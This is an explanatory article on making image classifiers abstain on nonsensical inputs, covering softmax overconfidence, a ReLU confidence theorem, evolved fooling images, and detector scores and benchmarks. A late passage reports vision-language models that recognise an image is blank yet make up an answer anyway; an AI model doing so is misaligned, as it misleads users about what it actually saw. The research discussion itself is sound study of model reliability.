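# Making a model say "I don't know" to nonsensical inputs

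## What it means to refuse a nonsensical input

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels people have given to a set of pictures. The usual first exercise is MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits with the classes 0 to 9. A network trained on MNIST will put any picture into one of those ten classes, even if the picture contains no digit. For at least a decade, researchers have looked for ways to make such a model return "I don't know" instead. Part of the problem is whether a model can learn which inputs it should answer.

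In *Passing a Chicken through an MNIST Model*, Dupont (2018) trained a small network to about 98% accuracy on digits, then gave it a photograph of a chicken converted to a greyscale image the size of an MNIST digit. The network gave the chicken a 99.9% probability of being a 5, higher than it gave some genuine 5s. To check that this wasn't a fluke, he fed in 10,000 pictures of clothing. For 63.4% of them, the network gave a single digit more than 99% probability.

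Dupont suggests that the network should have returned roughly 10% for each digit. That would be an improvement, but it is still the wrong kind of answer, because ten probabilities that sum to one imply that the picture shows a digit and that only its identity is in doubt. This is true of an illegible scrawl in a postcode box, but a chicken has no chance of being any of the ten digits. The model therefore needs a further option, which is to abstain by returning "I don't know".

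An input is nonsensical if the task does not apply to it, so every substantive answer is wrong. A valid input is one the task does apply to, so it has a correct answer.

The *input space* is the set of everything the network can accept, in Dupont's case every grid of 32 by 32 grey pixels. The *training distribution* is the probability distribution that produced the training pictures. Its *support* is the smallest closed region of the input space that holds all of its probability, or, loosely, the pictures that could have appeared in the training set. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input comes from some other distribution.

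Inside the network, successive layers turn the pixels into a list of numbers, and the numbers in the last hidden layer are the *features*. From the features the network computes one raw score per class, the *logits* $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The *softmax* function turns these into probabilities that sum to one over the known classes:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

To decide whether to accept an input, we compute another number, the *detector score*, and compare it with a threshold. Most of these scores use either the features or the logits (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*).

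### Four inputs that might deserve "I don't know"

People who want a model to abstain do not always have the same inputs in mind. For example, in the comments on *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022), a post by alyssavance about how rarely people make fatal mistakes, Ivan Vendrov guessed that existing networks could read MNIST with at most one error in a million if they answered "I don't know" for the confusing 0.2% of digits. When Ash Gray asked how, Vendrov proposed calibrating the network, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and having it abstain whenever no class reaches 90%. Gray then asked about random noise, abstract shapes and the rest of the input space.

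By that point Vendrov and Dupont were discussing different problems. Vendrov's rule suits badly written digits. Applied to Dupont's network as it stood, the rule would have accepted the chicken and at least 74.3% of the clothing, since that share scored above 95% confidence. Calibration would change the scores, but it matches confidence to accuracy on digits, so a calibrated network could still give a coat any score.

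A scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9 is a valid but ambiguous input. More training data will not settle which digit it is, so a model should split its probability between the two, or abstain if a mistake would be serious. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) built a set of such digits, trained networks on a mix of these and ordinary digits, and then tested the networks on images of clothing. It measured how evenly the softmax probabilities were spread over the classes. The spread separated clear digits from ambiguous ones. For clothing, it could be low, high or anything in between, and it varied from one network to the next, so it is a poor guide to whether an image shows a digit at all.

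A network trained only on digits written in ink on paper might be shown a 7 in chalk on a blackboard. This is covariate shift, where the inputs change but the correct labels do not, so the right output is still "7". If the network cannot classify chalk digits, abstaining is better than guessing, but it is still a failure because the input has a correct answer. An abstention on a valid input that the model should have answered is a false refusal.

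The letter K belongs to an unknown class, so it is an example of semantic shift. Every answer on the list is wrong for K, which makes it nonsensical for this task, but only barely, because it is a handwritten character and the designers could add a class for it. The chicken and television static have no meaning for the task, and no sensible extension of a list of written characters would include them.

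MonuMAI is a phone application that identifies the architectural style of a monument from a photograph, choosing among four styles (Hispanic-Muslim, Gothic, Renaissance and Baroque). *SeNeDiF-OOD* (Antequera-Sánchez, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that over more than four years, users sent it thousands of pictures, including blurred and rotated shots, monuments in other styles, and things that were not monuments. Some users deliberately sent reflections and repeating patterns to trigger false detections. A single "I don't know" would serve these people badly. The owner of the blurred photograph should take another one, the visitor to a monument in an unsupported style should learn that the application does not cover it, and the developers may want to keep that picture to train a fifth class.

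Whether an input counts as shifted or as belonging to an unknown class can also depend on the task. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) describes a classifier that is trained only on dogs and vehicles and then receives a cat. The cat belongs to an unknown class if the task is "dog or vehicle", but it is a valid animal of an unfamiliar kind if the task is "animal or vehicle". The training pictures are the same in both cases, so someone has to state the task before we can tell which inputs are valid.

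### New inputs and senseless inputs

It is tempting to treat "outside the support" and "invalid" as the same property. They come apart in both directions.

An input can be valid even if it is new to the model, as the chalk 7 is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a more serious example, in which a self-driving car designed for American roads is imported to Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layout all differ. The question "Is it safe to pull out?" still has a correct answer at a British roundabout, even if the car has never seen one before.

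Conversely, an input may look familiar but make no sense. Suppose a model that gives the day of the week for a date receives 31 April 2019. The format is right, and the training data includes many 31sts and many dates in April, but April has only 30 days. If every training example was a real date, 31 April lies just outside the support of the training distribution. Training sets are rarely that clean, though. If a postal scanner sometimes crops a torn stamp instead of a digit, and a clerk labels each of those crops "1", torn stamps lie inside the support but are still invalid inputs.

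The support matters because training fixes very little beyond it. The probability of class $y$ given picture $x$ is $p(y \mid x) = p(x, y)/p(x)$. For a picture that the training process could never have produced, the numerator and denominator are both zero, and as Mukhoti and colleagues point out, ambiguity between the classes then has no meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that in practice, perfect behaviour on the training support need not constrain behaviour anywhere else. But all this is as true of the chalk 7 as of the chicken, so we need the task, not just the training distribution, to tell them apart.

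It is also hard to say where the support ends, even without the difficulty of estimating it from samples. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) took a network that sorts small photographs into ten kinds of animal and vehicle and brightened its test pictures in steps. Accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Any choice of the step at which the pictures left the distribution looks arbitrary, and at the first step the network still gets four in five right. It can also be unclear whether an input is valid. Guérin and colleagues ask whether one badly overexposed dog in their set is still a dog.

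They propose rejecting whatever the model gets wrong, instead of judging inputs by their distribution. A model's *scope* is the set of inputs it gets right. Nonsensical inputs always fall outside the scope, since no available answer could be right, but so do ordinary digits that the network misreads. Validity depends only on the task, the support depends on the training data, and the scope depends on the particular model, so a second network trained on the same pictures may have a different scope. The scope is probably what matters most to someone running a safety-critical system. But it does not replace validity, because it does not distinguish a misread 7 from a chicken, and a better network can fix only the misread 7.

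The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) blurs these differences. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, complain that people use it ambiguously and may believe they have made progress on all such data when the progress holds only in limited cases. Even a careful definition can differ from how the term is applied. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, call a distribution OOD if its probability lies where the reference distribution has essentially none. Read literally, this covers drawings of dogs whenever the training set held only photographs. Yet they count such drawings as in-distribution because "dog" is still one of the labels, so in practice they are concerned with validity.

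### The comparison with a type error

Programming languages have long refused senseless inputs. They report a type error when an operation's input is of the wrong kind, such as when a program tries to add a number to a piece of text. Harper's textbook chapter *Type Safety* explains how this works for a small language. Under one of its rules, $a + b$ is a number if $a$ and $b$ are numbers. The type checker applies this rule to the program's text before the program runs, without doing the addition. No rule covers adding a number to text, so the checker rejects it. One can then prove that a program that passes never gets "stuck", meaning that it never reaches a state that is neither a finished value nor able to take another step.

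An image network also has a type. It accepts any array of the right size, and a sound file or a grid of the wrong dimensions will normally produce an error message. But this type is too broad. With 256 shades for each of 1,024 pixels, there are about $10^{2466}$ possible arrays, and almost all of them look like static. The chicken is also a well-typed input once it is shrunk to 32 by 32.

A narrower type, "array that depicts a handwritten digit", would exclude the picture of a chicken. But nobody has managed to write a rule for which arrays qualify, which is why people train digit classifiers on examples. One can train a second model to approximate this rule, but it will sometimes be wrong, whereas a type checker's results are proven. In language, whether an input is nonsensical also depends on context, since a sentence that is odd on its own can make sense in the right story.

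Type checkers have a limit of their own, and it carries over. Division takes two numbers, so 3 divided by 0 is well-typed, and yet it has no value. The chapter gives two remedies. The language can demand a proof that every divisor is non-zero, or it can check for zero while the program runs. Most languages do the second, because the first would reject too many good programs whose divisors are never zero in fact. (Those rejections are the programmer's version of false refusals.)

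Some questions have no answer, but their wording does not show it. "What is the largest prime?" has no answer because, as Euclid proved, there are infinitely many primes. Yet it is worded much like "What is the largest prime below 100?", whose answer is 97. One finds the difference by trying to answer the question. A filter that judges questions by their wording before they reach the model cannot catch this one unless it does some mathematics itself. So for some nonsensical inputs, the refusal has to come from the attempt to answer.

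### Measuring refusals

The literature on detectors relies mainly on two numbers, which a small invented example can illustrate. A detector scores twenty digits and five pictures of clothing, giving higher scores to inputs that look more acceptable. The digits receive 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.82, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.30. The clothing receives the following scores:

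| Clothing | Score | Digits that score higher (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Coat | 0.89 | 10 |
| Sandal | 0.72 | 16 |
| Shirt | 0.50 | 19 |
| Bag | 0.40 | 19 |
| Boot | 0.20 | 20 |

AUROC is the chance that the detector ranks a random valid input above a random OOD one. The detector ranks the digit higher in 84 of the 100 pairs of a digit and a garment, so the AUROC is 0.84. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. FPR@95 usually means the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. A threshold of 0.60 accepts 19 of the 20 digits. It also accepts the coat and the sandal, two of the five garments, so FPR@95 is 40%.

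FPR@95 and AUROC can change by very different amounts. If the digit at 0.60 had scored 0.35, the threshold would have to drop to 0.35, which would also admit the shirt and the bag. FPR@95 would double to 80%, while the AUROC would fall only to 0.82. FPR@95 also depends on which inputs count as positives. Zhang and colleagues count the OOD inputs as positives, so their threshold is the one that catches 95% of OOD inputs, and their false positives are valid inputs that are rejected. On the original scores, that threshold catches all five garments but also rejects ten digits, giving an FPR@95 of 50%. The AUROC is the same under either convention.

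Both numbers depend on which inputs the tester counts as valid, and testers disagree about shifted inputs. Many studies leave them out of the test or count them as OOD. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) objects that this contradicts the main aim of machine learning, which is to generalise beyond the training distribution. A good system generalises to the chalk 7 by reading it correctly, and still refuses to read the letter K. The "full-spectrum" test therefore counts shifted inputs like the chalk 7 as valid and penalises a detector for rejecting them.

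The penalty matters because some detectors reject shifted images. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier's answer did not change, but the picture's score fell 38.4% down the ranking under the detector ViM and 39.6% under ReAct. Such a drop does not count against a detector on a benchmark with no shifted images. In use, if the drop takes the picture below the threshold, the detector wrongly refuses an ostrich that the classifier had identified correctly.

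## Why an ordinary classifier answers every input

The softmax probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, sum to one over the known classes for every input, which leaves no probability for "none of these". With ten classes, the top probability is always at least 10%, and it equals 10% only when all ten logits are equal.

Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, which might help identify nonsensical inputs. Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities do not change. For example, if a three-class network computes the logits (2, 1, 0) for one picture and (−5, −6, −7) for another, both pictures get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, even though the second set could suggest weak support for all three classes.

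Only the gaps between the logits matter, and they matter a great deal. Multiplying (2, 1, 0) by ten gives (20, 10, 0), and the top probability goes from 0.67 to above 0.9999:

$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{1}+e^{0}} \approx \frac{7.39}{11.11} \approx 0.67 \qquad\qquad \frac{e^{20}}{e^{20}+e^{10}+e^{0}} \approx 0.99995$$

### What training leaves open

The closed set of answers explains why Dupont's network had to call the chicken a digit, but not why it gave the 5 a probability of 99.9%. A network could give ten equal probabilities to anything that isn't a digit. Ordinary training gives it no reason to. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the *cross-entropy loss*,

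$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{y_i}(x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th training picture and $y_i$ is its label. Only training pictures appear in this sum. Two networks that agree on all of them have the same loss, even if one gives the chicken 10% for each digit and the other is certain that it is a 5.

The loss is also lower when the correct class's logit is further above the others. If the first class is correct, the logits (2, 1, 0) give a loss of $-\log 0.67 \approx 0.41$, while (20, 10, 0) give a loss below 0.0001. Once a network classifies its training pictures correctly, it can still reduce the loss by scaling up the logits, and the loss does not increase if the logits for chickens grow too.

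The loss does not determine how a network responds to inputs unlike its training data, so the response depends partly on chance. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports on networks trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten classes of animals and vehicles. The runs differed only in their random seed, yet in some of them the network gave highly confident labels to photographs of house numbers. The AUROC for separating house numbers from CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.034 across runs. For photographs of other kinds of object, which look more like the training set, the standard deviation was only 0.005.

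### Certainty far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for one common family of networks, confidence approaches certainty as the input moves away from the origin of the input space in almost every direction. The hidden units in these networks use the *ReLU* function, $\max(0, t)$. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and an offset, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The proof takes four steps.

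1. Fix which units are on (a positive total) and which are off. Every layer then only multiplies and adds, so the logits are $f(x) = Vx + a$, where the matrix $V$ has one row $v_k$ per class. The inputs that share an on/off pattern form a convex region with flat sides. The number of patterns is finite, so a finite number of regions covers the whole input space.
2. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, so that $\alpha x$ travels outwards along a ray. A convex region contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so the ray cannot leave a region and come back to it. With finitely many regions, it must at some point enter one that it never leaves.
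3. In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$. Let $k^*$ be the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$. Its lead over class $j$ is $\alpha\,(v_{k^*} - v_j)\cdot x + (a_{k^*} - a_j)$, which grows without bound as $\alpha$ grows.
4. The softmax probability of $k^*$ is $1 / (1 + \sum_{j \neq k^*} e^{-\text{lead}_j})$. Every exponential shrinks to zero, so the probability tends to one.

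If the offsets are zero and the three values of $v_k \cdot x$ are 0.2, 0.1 and 0, then $\alpha = 10$ gives the logits (2, 1, 0) and $\alpha = 100$ gives (20, 10, 0).

Step 3 needs a single winner, so the theorem assumes that $V$ does not have two identical rows in any region. Ties can then occur only for a set of inputs with zero volume, which is why the result holds for "almost any" $x$. Hein and colleagues regard this assumption as very weak, and if a region violates it, the theorem stops applying only to the points in that region.

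Dividing all the logits by a constant, the usual way to calibrate a network, does not solve the problem, because a gap between logits that grows without bound still does so after the division. Using several networks does not help either, at least with the standard measures of uncertainty. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that measures computed from several ReLU networks also settle to fixed values far from the data.

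The theorem does not cover the chicken, though, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and multiplying a picture by a large number soon takes it out of that range. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this and tested how much it matters. They scaled up images of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident in each one. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then brought the scaled images back into the valid range. The MNIST network was still more than 95% confident on 98.7% of them, and the CIFAR-10 network on 99.9%.

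Unscaled noise gave more mixed results. The CIFAR-10 network's top probability averaged 83% on smoothed noise, compared with 95% on valid photographs. The MNIST network's averaged only 46% on noise, 65% on clothing and 82% on handwritten letters, so it was most confident about the non-digit images that look most like digits. Within the pixel range, the theorem does not reliably predict which nonsensical inputs will get a confident label.

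It is also a theorem about ReLU networks, and *Exactness at Inference* (2026) cautions that people often overstate the scope of such results. Many current models are transformers, which include *layer normalisation*, a step that rescales the numbers in a layer to a standard mean and spread. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied networks in the limit of infinite width. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make the expected output grow without bound. A single such layer anywhere in the network keeps the expected output within a finite bound for every input. This blocks step 3 of the proof, but a bounded output can still be confident, because a lead of ten is enough for a probability of 0.9999.

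### Fooling images

Four years before the theorem, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) reported in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* that a network confidently classified nonsensical images whose pixel values were well within the valid range. Their evolutionary algorithm altered images at random and kept an image whenever the network gave it a higher probability for some class than any earlier image. In one version, the images began as noise and each pixel changed independently. In the other, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. They had hoped the results would be recognisable, since people had used the second method to evolve pictures of real objects.

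Most of the resulting images were unrecognisable. Against a network trained on MNIST, both independent-pixel and patterned images reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, though they looked nothing like digits. AlexNet, trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool. Independent-pixel images reached a median confidence of only 21.6% after 20,000 generations, although images for 45 classes reached 99% or more. Patterned images reached a median of 88.1% after 5,000 generations.

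The patterned image that AlexNet labelled a baseball has red stitching on a white background, and the one it labelled a starfish has orange against the blue of water. A classifier learns $p(y \mid x)$, so it only needs features that separate one class from the others. Red stitching separates baseballs from the other 999 classes, even if no ball is present. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the part of input space a classifier assigns to a class is therefore much larger than the part its training pictures occupy, and that an image deep inside it can get high confidence without resembling any of those pictures.

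"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" also tested a natural remedy, adding the fooling images to the training set as a class of their own. This failed on MNIST. After 15 rounds of evolving images and retraining, the extra class made up a quarter of the training set, but evolution still produced new images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, adding 9,000 fooling images as a 1,001st class lowered the median confidence on newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%.

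But the ImageNet network had learned to recognise the look of the pattern-making method rather than nonsense. When Nguyen and colleagues gave it 70 recognisable pictures that people had bred with the same method, it put 45 of them in the fooling class. They suspect that the method's look is easy to tell from a photograph but hard to tell from a handwritten digit, which would explain why the remedy worked for the ImageNet network but not for the digit network.

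In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated these experiments on AlexNet and two later networks, and added a simpler search that changes only a few pixels of a black image. The table gives the median confidence across the 1,000 classes. The searches for the first two methods were as long as in 2014.

| Network | Independent pixels | Patterns | A few pixels on black | A few pixels on black, after retraining |
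|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 25.9% | 90.8% | 96.9% | 97.2% |
| ResNet-50 (2015) | 28.7% | 51.6% | 98.0% | 99.7% |
| ViT-B/16 (2020) | 95.1% | 79.5% | 99.6% | 99.99% |

ViT-B/16, a transformer and the newest of the three networks, was the easiest to fool with independent pixels and with the sparse images, which changed under 4% of the black canvas. The last column shows results after each network was given an extra class trained on 10,000 fooling images and the search ran three times as long. Retraining defeated one attack. Independent pixels had reached 79.5% confidence on ResNet-50 with a longer search, but reached only 2.6% after retraining. For patterned images on AlexNet, however, confidence fell only from 90.8% to 84.0%, a much smaller drop than in 2014, probably because Gupta and colleagues adjusted only the network's final layer, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained a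 new network.

All of these images were found by searching for ones the network would classify confidently, so they show that a network can be confident about nonsense but not how often this happens by accident. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tested ImageNet classifiers on simple synthetic images, using a threshold on the top probability that accepted 95% of valid photographs. A vision transformer and a modern convolutional network, ConvNeXt, both rejected every black, white and grey image. But the same ConvNeXt accepted 60.5% of the images in another synthetic set. Pretraining on a larger collection of photographs cut that to 13.5%.

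### One yes/no output per class

If the trouble is that the probabilities must sum to one, an easy remedy is to drop that requirement. A *one-vs-all* classifier asks a separate yes/no question for each class, and passes each logit through its own *sigmoid* function:

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_k}}$$

The logits (−5, −6, −7), which softmax turned into a top probability of 0.67, now give three probabilities below 0.01. The network can answer "no" to every class, and we can read that as "none of these". The loss for a picture of class $y$ becomes

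$$-\log p_y - \sum_{j \neq y} \log (1 - p_j),$$

so each training picture serves as a positive example for its own class and a negative example for all the others.

This makes the right answer possible but doesn't teach the network when to give it. The negative examples for "is this a 5?" are the other nine digits, so the network learns what distinguishes a 5 from a 3 or an 8. An image of a chicken may have enough of those features to be classified as a 5.

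The ReLU argument also partly holds here. Far out along a ray, each logit is still $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$. If $v_k \cdot x$ is negative for every class, all the probabilities tend to zero and the network correctly rejects the input. If it is positive for even one class, that class's probability tends to one, as before. High confidence is no longer inevitable, but nothing in the training prevents it.

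*Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers* (Padhy, Nado and colleagues, 2020) compared softmax and one-vs-all classifiers on the same architecture and found that the gain from one-vs-all depended on the training set. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, switching to one-vs-all raised the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.89 against house numbers, and from 0.73 to 0.84 against CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred other classes. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC rose only from 0.64 to 0.67 against house numbers and stayed at 0.80 against CIFAR-10.

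Padhy and colleagues also tried a version that computes each logit from the distance between the picture's features and a learned centre for the class, so confidence has to fall as the features move away. It did worse than softmax in all four comparisons, partly because it also gave low confidence to valid pictures that it misclassified, which AUROC still counts as valid.

Shah (2026) ran a more practical test in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, training a network to sort photographs of apple leaves into four diseases and "healthy", then giving it cars, textures and flowers. With softmax, the AUROC was 0.48 for cars, so the network was about as confident about cars as about leaves. One-vs-all outputs raised this to 0.75, and raised textures from 0.78 to 0.84, with no loss of accuracy on leaves. For flowers, the results table shows a rise from 0.42 to 0.79, but the discussion gives the softmax figure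 as 0.58, so the true gain may be smaller. With one-vs-all outputs, the FPR@95 was still 90% for cars, 75% for flowers and 66% for textures. One-vs-all outputs have almost no downside and are probably a better default, but a filter with those error rates would not be much use in practice.

### Newer vision models

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested whether foreign images are easier to detect when the classifier is more accurate. It used 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods, and averaged the results of 21 detectors on each. Among versions less accurate than the original, detection improved with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.38). Among the more accurate ones, detection got very slightly worse as accuracy rose (−0.08). The newer training methods narrow the range of the top logits, so those of valid and foreign images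 overlap more.

Unlike an ordinary classifier, a vision-language model, which answers questions about an image in words, can decline to answer. It also uses softmax, but the options are possible next words, and some sequences of words amount to "I can't see anything in this image". How likely the model is to respond this way to a blank image depends on its training.

Some vision-language models answer most questions even when the image contains little or no useful information. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, answered 73% of questions when the image was entirely black, and 73% to 75% when it was white, grey or noise. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) describes a test with an explicit "unknown" option. Under heavy noise, two of the seven models chose it about 80% of the time and four chose it 3% of the time or less. When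 the image was heavily blackened, no model chose it more than 9% of the time.

*To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) reports much better results for some models. Of the nine open models tested, those of the Qwen3-VL generation refused 93% to 98% of the time when the image was blank, while Pixtral-12B answered 72% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with *Seeing without Looking*, where a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters never chose "unknown" for any kind of image. The tests degrade the image differently and count different things as declining, and how often a model declines seems to depend heavily on such details.

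Larger models of the same generation did not do better. Hong and Quan measured how often a model detected that the image was blank but made up an answer anyway. The rate rose from 25.5% in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to 40.1% in the 72-billion-parameter version. This behaviour almost disappeared in the Qwen3-VL generation.

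## Judging an input by the classifier's outputs and features

A network that gives random noise 90% confidence might still give real digits 99%. A threshold between the two would then let it refuse the noise without retraining or examples of nonsense. *Post-hoc* scores apply this idea using only the logits or features of an existing classifier. Recent comparisons test about twenty of these scores, many of which are variations on the six described here.

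### Scores from the logits

The simplest score is the top softmax probability, $\max_k p_k$, which *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed as a baseline. An MNIST classifier's top probability averaged 91% on random noise. That is badly wrong as a level of confidence, but the top probability was still higher for a digit than for a noise image 90% of the time (an AUROC of 0.90). The same classifier's AUROC was 0.96 against handwritten characters and 0.85 against printed ones. A text classifier's AUROC was only 0.75 against newsgroup posts on subjects left out of its training.

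Two other scores keep the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. The maximum logit is just the largest $z_k$. The *energy score* combines all the logits:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

(The name comes from physics. The "energy" is minus this quantity, so valid inputs should have low energy and a high score.) Suppose a three-class network computes the logits (5, 1, 1) for one picture and (1, −3, −3) for another:

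| Logits | Top softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 1) | 0.96 | 5 | 5.04 |
| (1, −3, −3) | 0.96 | 1 | 1.04 |

Softmax cannot tell these pictures apart, but with an energy threshold of 3, the network would answer the first and refuse the second.

The three scores satisfy $\log \max_k p_k = \max_k z_k - s_{\text{energy}}$, so any two determine the third. The maximum logit and the energy score are close when one class dominates, as in the table, but they can differ greatly when there are many classes. If all 1,000 logits of an ImageNet classifier are zero, every class gets the same probability, but the energy score is $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$. If one logit is 5 and the other 999 are −5, the prediction clearly favours one class, but the energy score is only about 5.0. The maximum logit ranks these two inputs in the opposite order.

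Valid pictures are also not guaranteed to have higher logits. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the probabilities, so adding 10 to every logit of a training picture would not change the loss. Training therefore never directly rewards a high overall logit level for valid inputs. The energy score works only if this level happens to be higher for valid inputs, which may be true of some networks and not others.

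### Scores from the features

The last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits. Since there are more features than logits, the features can change in many directions without changing any logit or any score computed only from the logits. This is one reason to look at the feature vector $h(x)$ itself.

The *Mahalanobis* score measures how far $h(x)$ is from the nearest class, in units that reflect how much the features usually vary. It uses the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ in the training set, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the features vary around those averages:

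$$s_{\text{Mah}}(x) = -\min_c\, (h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and the nearest class average is (0, 0). A picture with features (10, 0) is one standard deviation away, so its squared distance is 1. A picture with features (0, 10) is ten standard deviations away, so its squared distance is 100. In ordinary distance, both pictures are equally far from the average.

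Mahalanobis distance treats every class as a cloud with the same particular shape. The *nearest-neighbour* score doesn't require the classes to have any particular shape. It is minus the distance from the input to the $k$-th closest training picture, measured between feature vectors scaled to length one. The system has to store features for the training pictures and search them for every new input. In *COMBOOD*, Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026) add the two kinds of distance together because they find that Mahalanobis distance works well for inputs far from the training data but poorly for closer ones.

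ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, is a hybrid that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022. It first finds the directions in which the training features vary most. It then removes the part of $h(x)$ that lies along those directions, leaving a residual $r(x)$, which should be small for a valid picture. The length of the residual, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$, becomes the logit of an extra class meaning "none of these":

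$$p_0 = \frac{e^{\alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert}}{e^{\alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert} + \sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ scales the extra logit so that its average over the training set matches that of the largest real logit. If the real logits are (5, 1, 1), raising the extra logit from 2 to 8 raises $p_0$, the probability of "none of these", from about 5% to 95%. Ranking pictures by $p_0$ gives the same order as ranking them by $\alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert - s_{\text{energy}}(x)$, so ViM is the energy score with a penalty for features that point in unusual directions.

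### Results on near and far inputs

Benchmarks such as Zhang and colleagues' call an OOD set *near* if its classes resemble the known ones and *far* if they do not. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) compares several scores on classifiers trained on ImageNet. The table gives the FPR@95, the percentage of foreign pictures accepted, which would be 95% for a useless score. The far figures are averages over five sets, which cover plants and animals, scenes, textures and assorted objects. The near figures are for NINCO, from which Bitterwolf and colleagues removed by hand pictures that belong to an ImageNet class.

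| Score | ResNet-50, far | ConvNeXt-B, far | Swin-B, far | ResNet-50, near | ConvNeXt-B, near | Swin-B, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 65 | 78 | 61 | 76 | 82 | 81 |
| Maximum logit | 58 | 69 | 64 | – | – | – |
| Energy | 59 | 50 | 78 | 78 | 67 | – |
| Nearest neighbour | 64 | 67 | 69 | 78 | 76 | 77 |
| ViM | 62 | 52 | 60 | – | – | – |
| SCALE | 25 | 49 | 98 | 61 | 68 | 97 |

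(Hassan and colleagues took the maximum-logit and ViM figures from earlier work and give no near results for them. The table omits the energy score's near result on Swin-B because the published row is identical to the one for softmax, which is probably a copying error.)

SCALE, the best-performing score on ResNet-50, multiplies the features by a factor computed from them and then takes the energy score. It accepts only a quarter of the far pictures on ResNet-50 but nearly all of them on Swin-B, a transformer. Its AUROC on Swin-B is 0.29, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it usually ranks a foreign picture above a valid one. Hassan and colleagues suggest that this happens because newer networks use different normalisation and activation functions. The plain energy score also does worse than softmax on Swin-B, although it does much better on ConvNeXt-B.

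The averages also hide large differences between far sets. On ResNet-50, ViM accepts 15% of textures but 83% of the pictures in Places, a collection of scenes. The nearest-neighbour score accepts 16% of textures and 82% of Places. Testing either score only on textures would therefore make it seem far more reliable than it is.

Near inputs are harder for almost every score, and those in a test from September 2026 are harder still. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 mislabelled pictures from ImageNet's own validation set, such as a fish called a Denison barb labelled as an electric ray. They kept only pictures for which their annotators agreed on a specific class outside ImageNet's 1,000. They tested 21 scores on eight classifiers. The best combination of score and classifier, a variant of Mahalanobis distance on a model with 7 billion parameters, still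 accepted 64.4% of the pictures. For ResNet-50, the best score accepted 80.2%.

Other benchmarks take their foreign pictures from separate collections, so a detector may benefit from differences in how people gathered the pictures. The test by Rozumnyi and colleagues removes that advantage. It may also be unusually hard, since a person once mistook every picture in it for a member of a known class. And if the training set contains the same kinds of mistake, which seems likely, some of these pictures may fall within the training distribution, like the torn stamps that a clerk labelled "1".

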